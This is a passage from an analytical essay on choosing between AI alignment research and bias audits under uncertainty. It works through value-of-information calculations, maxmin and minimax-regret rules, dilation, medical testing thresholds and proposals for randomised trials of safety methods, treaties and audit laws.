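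The rules give different answers in the backfire case largely because the range for e reaches 0.10, ten times the 0.01 that an average grant might achieve. If the range is instead −0.02 to 0.01, research does harm on average, and its largest regret is 4,500 units compared with 1,500 for audits. Audits are then the better choice under expected utility, minimax regret, and every version of α-maxmin and the exponential smooth model. For a monitoring programme with an effect between 0.006 and 0.01, research is the better choice under all of these rules, except α-maxmin when α is below about 0.36. For grants like these, better evidence about e would help more in choosing between research and audits than agreeing on a decision rule would.

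## Deciding whether to test before acting

Before choosing between research and audits, the director could pay for better forecasts of p or for a trial of the research. Either would cost money and delay the grant, so she needs to know what the result would be worth.

### What it is worth to learn p or e

The value of information is how much a choice improves, on average, when someone makes it after learning something instead of before. This example returns to the backfire case and treats the four combinations of the highest and lowest p and e as equally likely. Audits would prevent 500 units of harm, and the table shows how many units research would prevent.

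| | e is −0.02 | e is 0.10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.01 | −200 | 1,000 | 400 |
| p is 0.20 | −4,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Average | −2,100 | 10,500 | 4,200 |

If the director has to choose now and maximises expected utility, she funds research and saves 4,200 units on average. If she can learn e first, she funds research when e is 0.10, which saves 10,500, and audits when e is −0.02, which saves 500. The average is 5,500, so learning e is worth 1,300 units. If she learns p instead, she funds research when p is 0.20, which saves 8,000, and audits when p is 0.01, which saves 500. The average is then 4,250, so learning p is worth 50. Learning both is worth 1,300, the same as learning e alone, because research with an effect of 0.10 saves more than audits even at the lower p.

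Information has value only if it could change what she does. The two possible values of p differ by a factor of twenty, but learning p changes her decision only when p is 0.01. In that case, she switches to audits and gains just 100 units.

Other numbers can reverse the ranking. If the two possible values of e were 0.03 and 0.05, she would fund research either way, so learning e would be worth nothing and learning p would still be worth 50 units. If the audits also saved 4,000 units instead of 500, learning p would be worth 1,800 and learning e 425. Better forecasts of catastrophe are therefore most useful to someone who already understands the remedy fairly well and has a good alternative. With the original figures, learning e is worth 2,600 units times the probability of a backfire, as long as she would otherwise fund research. If she thought a backfire had a 1 per cent chance, a perfect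 test of e would be worth 26 units.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. A test that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whichever value e has, is worth 670 units, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 40. A test that is right less than about 79 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because she would fund research even after a bad result. But several funders can use the same result, so a perfect test of e would be worth 13,000 units in total to ten foundations facing the same decision.

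### Why a maxmin chooser may pay nothing for a test

Under maxmin, the director without a test funds audits and scores −199,500. With a perfect test of e, she would fund research after a good result and audits after a bad one. In her worst case, p is 0.20 and e is −0.02, so the result is bad, she funds audits, and she still scores −199,500. Because the test doesn't improve her worst-case score, she wouldn't give up any units for it in advance, even though a good result would let her save 20,000 units instead of 500 at the highest p.

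An imperfect test looks even worse to her. If one in twenty harmful programmes passes, then in the worst case she has a 95 per cent chance of saving 500 units and a 5 per cent chance of doing 4,000 units of harm. The average is a gain of 275 units, which is less than the 500 she gets by ignoring the test.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, proved a general version of this result. A policymaker chooses between a new policy and the status quo after seeing some data. If the status quo's worst possible outcome can occur in a situation where the new policy would do no better, then keeping the status quo is optimal under maxmin, whatever the data show. Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 for this kind of reason, as quoted in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

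Under minimax regret, by contrast, a perfect test of e reduces the director's largest regret from 4,500 units to zero, so she would give up as much as 4,500 units for it. In common kinds of randomised trial, the rule roughly amounts to choosing the treatment that did better on average. But *Starting Small* (2024) notes that minimax regret can also recommend ignoring data.

Tests can have value under maxmin. The test is worth zero here partly because the director can't rule out that research is certain to backfire. If she knew the chance of success was at least one in ten, a perfect test would guarantee her an average saving of at least 2,450 units at the highest p, and would be worth 1,950.

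The other reason is that she has a safe alternative, the audits, and no test result makes them better. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives an example with no safe alternative. There are two actions and two states of the world. Each action gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other, and each state could have any probability from 0 to 1. Perfect information is worth 2 to a maxmin chooser but never more than 1 to someone with a single prior.

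Something similar happens with the two research programmes, exactly one of which cuts a known p of 0.20 by 4 per cent. Without a test, a maxmin director funds audits and saves 500. If a test shows her which programme works, she is certain to save 8,000, so the test is worth 7,500 to her. It would be worth 4,000 to someone who thought the programmes equally likely to work, or to a maxmin director who could split her money between them. A maxmin chooser can therefore be eager to test which of two programmes works, yet unwilling to fund a test of whether a single programme works at all.

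### Evidence that a cautious person would pay to avoid

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower the expected utility of someone who has a single prior and updates it in the usual way. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that this fails for maxmin. In its example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and the rest are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and a bet on a marble drawn from it wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

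The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 and a maxmin chooser takes it. If she first learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from zero to one, a widening that statisticians call dilation. The bet's worst value is then −1, so she declines it and gets nothing. Knowing this in advance, she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, cite aversion to information as a reason to doubt that ambiguity aversion is rational. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a person who avoids information gives it up to keep control over her later choice. If she could commit in advance to a plan for each possible result, she could plan to ignore the result, so information could never make her worse off. The person with the urns would lose nothing by learning which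 urn it was if she could commit to taking the bet.

In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) argues that the alleged conflict depends on a mistake about what people are planning for. An investor waiting for news of a drug trial may expect a full report, a partial one or none. Theorists who make the standard argument assume that she expects exactly the announcement they have in mind. In Hill's analysis, she turns information down only if it would compromise other information she expected. A director could similarly refuse a quick trial that would rule out a better one.

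Bradley and Steele accept that people may have imprecise beliefs but reject maxmin. They prefer a more permissive rule, which sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires them to. Siniscalchi's reply is more useful to a foundation that keeps maxmin, because its board can commit itself by publishing, before a trial starts, which grant will follow each result. This stops the board from changing its plan because of dilation, but it doesn't make a maxmin board willing to pay for the trial.

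### When a doctor should order a test

Doctors face the same three options. They don't treat the patient if illness is very unlikely, treat at once if it is very likely, and order a test if the probability is in between. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, used the smooth model to work out how ambiguity aversion moves the two thresholds between these options.

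When the chance of illness is ambiguous, the thresholds for testing and for treating both fall. A doctor who would have left the patient alone becomes more willing to test, and one who would have tested becomes more willing to treat at once. When the treatment's failure rate is ambiguous, a doctor who would have treated at once becomes more willing to test first, and one who would have tested becomes more willing to leave the patient alone.

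The earlier medical examples show the pattern if we add a test that is right 90 per cent of the time. In the first two rows below, the test checks whether the patient has the disease. In the last two, the patient is certainly ill and the test predicts whether the drug will fail.

| What is ambiguous | Best estimate | Highest credible value | Choice on the best estimate | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
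| Chance of illness | 2% | 5% | Leave alone | Test |
| Chance of illness | 60% | 80% | Test | Treat |
| Failure rate | 25% | 40% | Treat | Test |
| Failure rate | 95% | 99% | Test | Leave alone |

Ambiguity aversion shifts the range in which testing is best but doesn't clearly widen or narrow it, so Sevim and Felder can't say whether it leads to more tests overall. They report that earlier work disagreed. Snow found that people who are more averse to ambiguity place more value on information that reduces it, whereas Hoy and colleagues used ambiguity aversion to explain why few people take genetic tests. The difference depends partly on what people dislike, since a patient who dislikes not knowing which result she will get is less willing to be tested, whether the ambiguity is about the disease or the treatment.

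If we treat a foundation's doubts about alignment research like doubts about a drug, caution should make the foundation more willing to run a trial first when it is about to fund a large programme. But if it already leans towards audits, it may refuse even the trial, and then it will never get the evidence that could change its mind.

### Trials that could raise the lowest effect

A good result doesn't automatically raise the bottom of the director's range. If her set of priors includes one under which the research is certain to backfire, then under that prior a good result from an imperfect test is a test error. She has to decide to drop that prior, on the grounds that people have looked for the backfire in the right place and not found it. She should write down before the trial what result would justify dropping it.

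False assurance is the possible backfire of alignment research that most needs a test. A developer could secretly plant serious faults in some of its models, randomly choose which review teams see the new safety method's results, and ask all the teams which models they would release. If the teams that see the results approve fewer of the faulty models, the method is reducing false assurance, at least for faults of that kind. The trial needs to be large. If each group of teams reviewed 100 faulty models, and the group without the results approved 60 while the group with them approved 45, the difference would only just stand out from chance. The same percentages with 400 models in each group would be clear evidence of an effect.

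Even a very large trial on today's models would leave uncertainty about an intervention's effect, because those models may differ from the systems that matter. Montiel Olea and colleagues study a similar problem, in which a policymaker has trial results only from other countries. Suppose the effect in her own country could differ from the effect in the most similar one by more than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate. One of the rules that minimise her largest possible regret then uses that estimate alone. Under this rule, she gives the policy to everyone if the estimate is high enough, to nobody if it is low enough, and to part of the population in between. By the same reasoning, a moderately good result on current models would justify funding part of a research programme.

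The lowest effect of a treaty that halts development depends mainly on whether inspectors would find a secret project. Governments could test this by hiding a mock training project and timing how long inspectors take to find it. In Gan's model, a country that is behind could catch up in under six months once a halt has lasted two years, so inspectors would have to find most such projects faster than that. To test a slowdown by companies, an observer could record how far behind rivals are and how much safety research comes out, both before and after a short pause. Rivals gaining ground during a six-week pause would be strong evidence against a longer unilateral one, but a lack of gains would be little evidence about a year-long pause, since rivals may not change their plans in response to such a short one.

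Bias audits are the easiest to test. An auditor could measure twenty hiring products, publish the results for ten chosen by lottery, and measure all twenty again a year later. The other ten would be the comparison group that *Gender Shades* lacked. A city with a new audit law could choose by lottery which employers must comply first, then send matched applications to employers in both groups. The test would show that the law works if applicants from disadvantaged groups got more interviews from the employers that had to comply, including any that dropped their software, than from the others. This takes longer than comparing published ratios, but it measures whether the law helps the applicants it is meant to protect.

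Such a trial would help an expected-utility director choose between kinds of audit, but not between audits and research. She would prefer research at 4,200 whether the audits save nothing or 1,000 units. For a maxmin director, the trial could restore the guaranteed benefit that she could no longer count on after the evidence from New York.

### When waiting costs more than it teaches

Suppose the benefits of research would accrue evenly over the four years before powerful AI arrives, and a perfect trial of e takes one of those years. If the research works, the director saves 7,875 units instead of 10,500. If it doesn't, she still saves 500 with audits. The average is about 4,190, slightly less than the 4,200 she would get by funding research immediately, so the trial isn't worth the wait. If powerful AI were eight years away, the average would be about 4,840 and the trial would be worthwhile.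 With four years left, better forecasts of p, which are worth 50 units, justify a delay of at most about 18 days.

She can often avoid the choice between acting and waiting by starting small. If spending the first tenth of the research money is enough to reveal e, and the rest does as much good when spent slightly later, she expects to save 5,370 units, nearly as much as with a perfect test in advance. A maxmin director would still refuse. In her worst case, the first stage does 400 units of harm and she spends the remaining nine tenths on audits that save 450 units, so she saves only 50 units instead of 500. She would accept a first stage that could not do harm, such as a trial on small models that nobody will release.

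A staged programme also needs a stopping point. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) models an ambiguity-averse person who chooses repeatedly between a safe option and one with an uncertain payoff. Her best strategy is to return to the safe option whenever her confidence in the uncertain one falls below a threshold that depends on how averse she is to ambiguity.

Stopping an intervention helps only if it undoes the harm or prevents more of it. A city can repeal an audit law, and most of its effects will fade. A government can end a pause on AI development, but its companies may not regain a lead they have lost. Nobody can withdraw a published training method that turns out to make AI more powerful. When research carries a serious risk of making AI more powerful, the first stage should therefore take place inside one organisation, which publishes the method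 only if the trial goes well.
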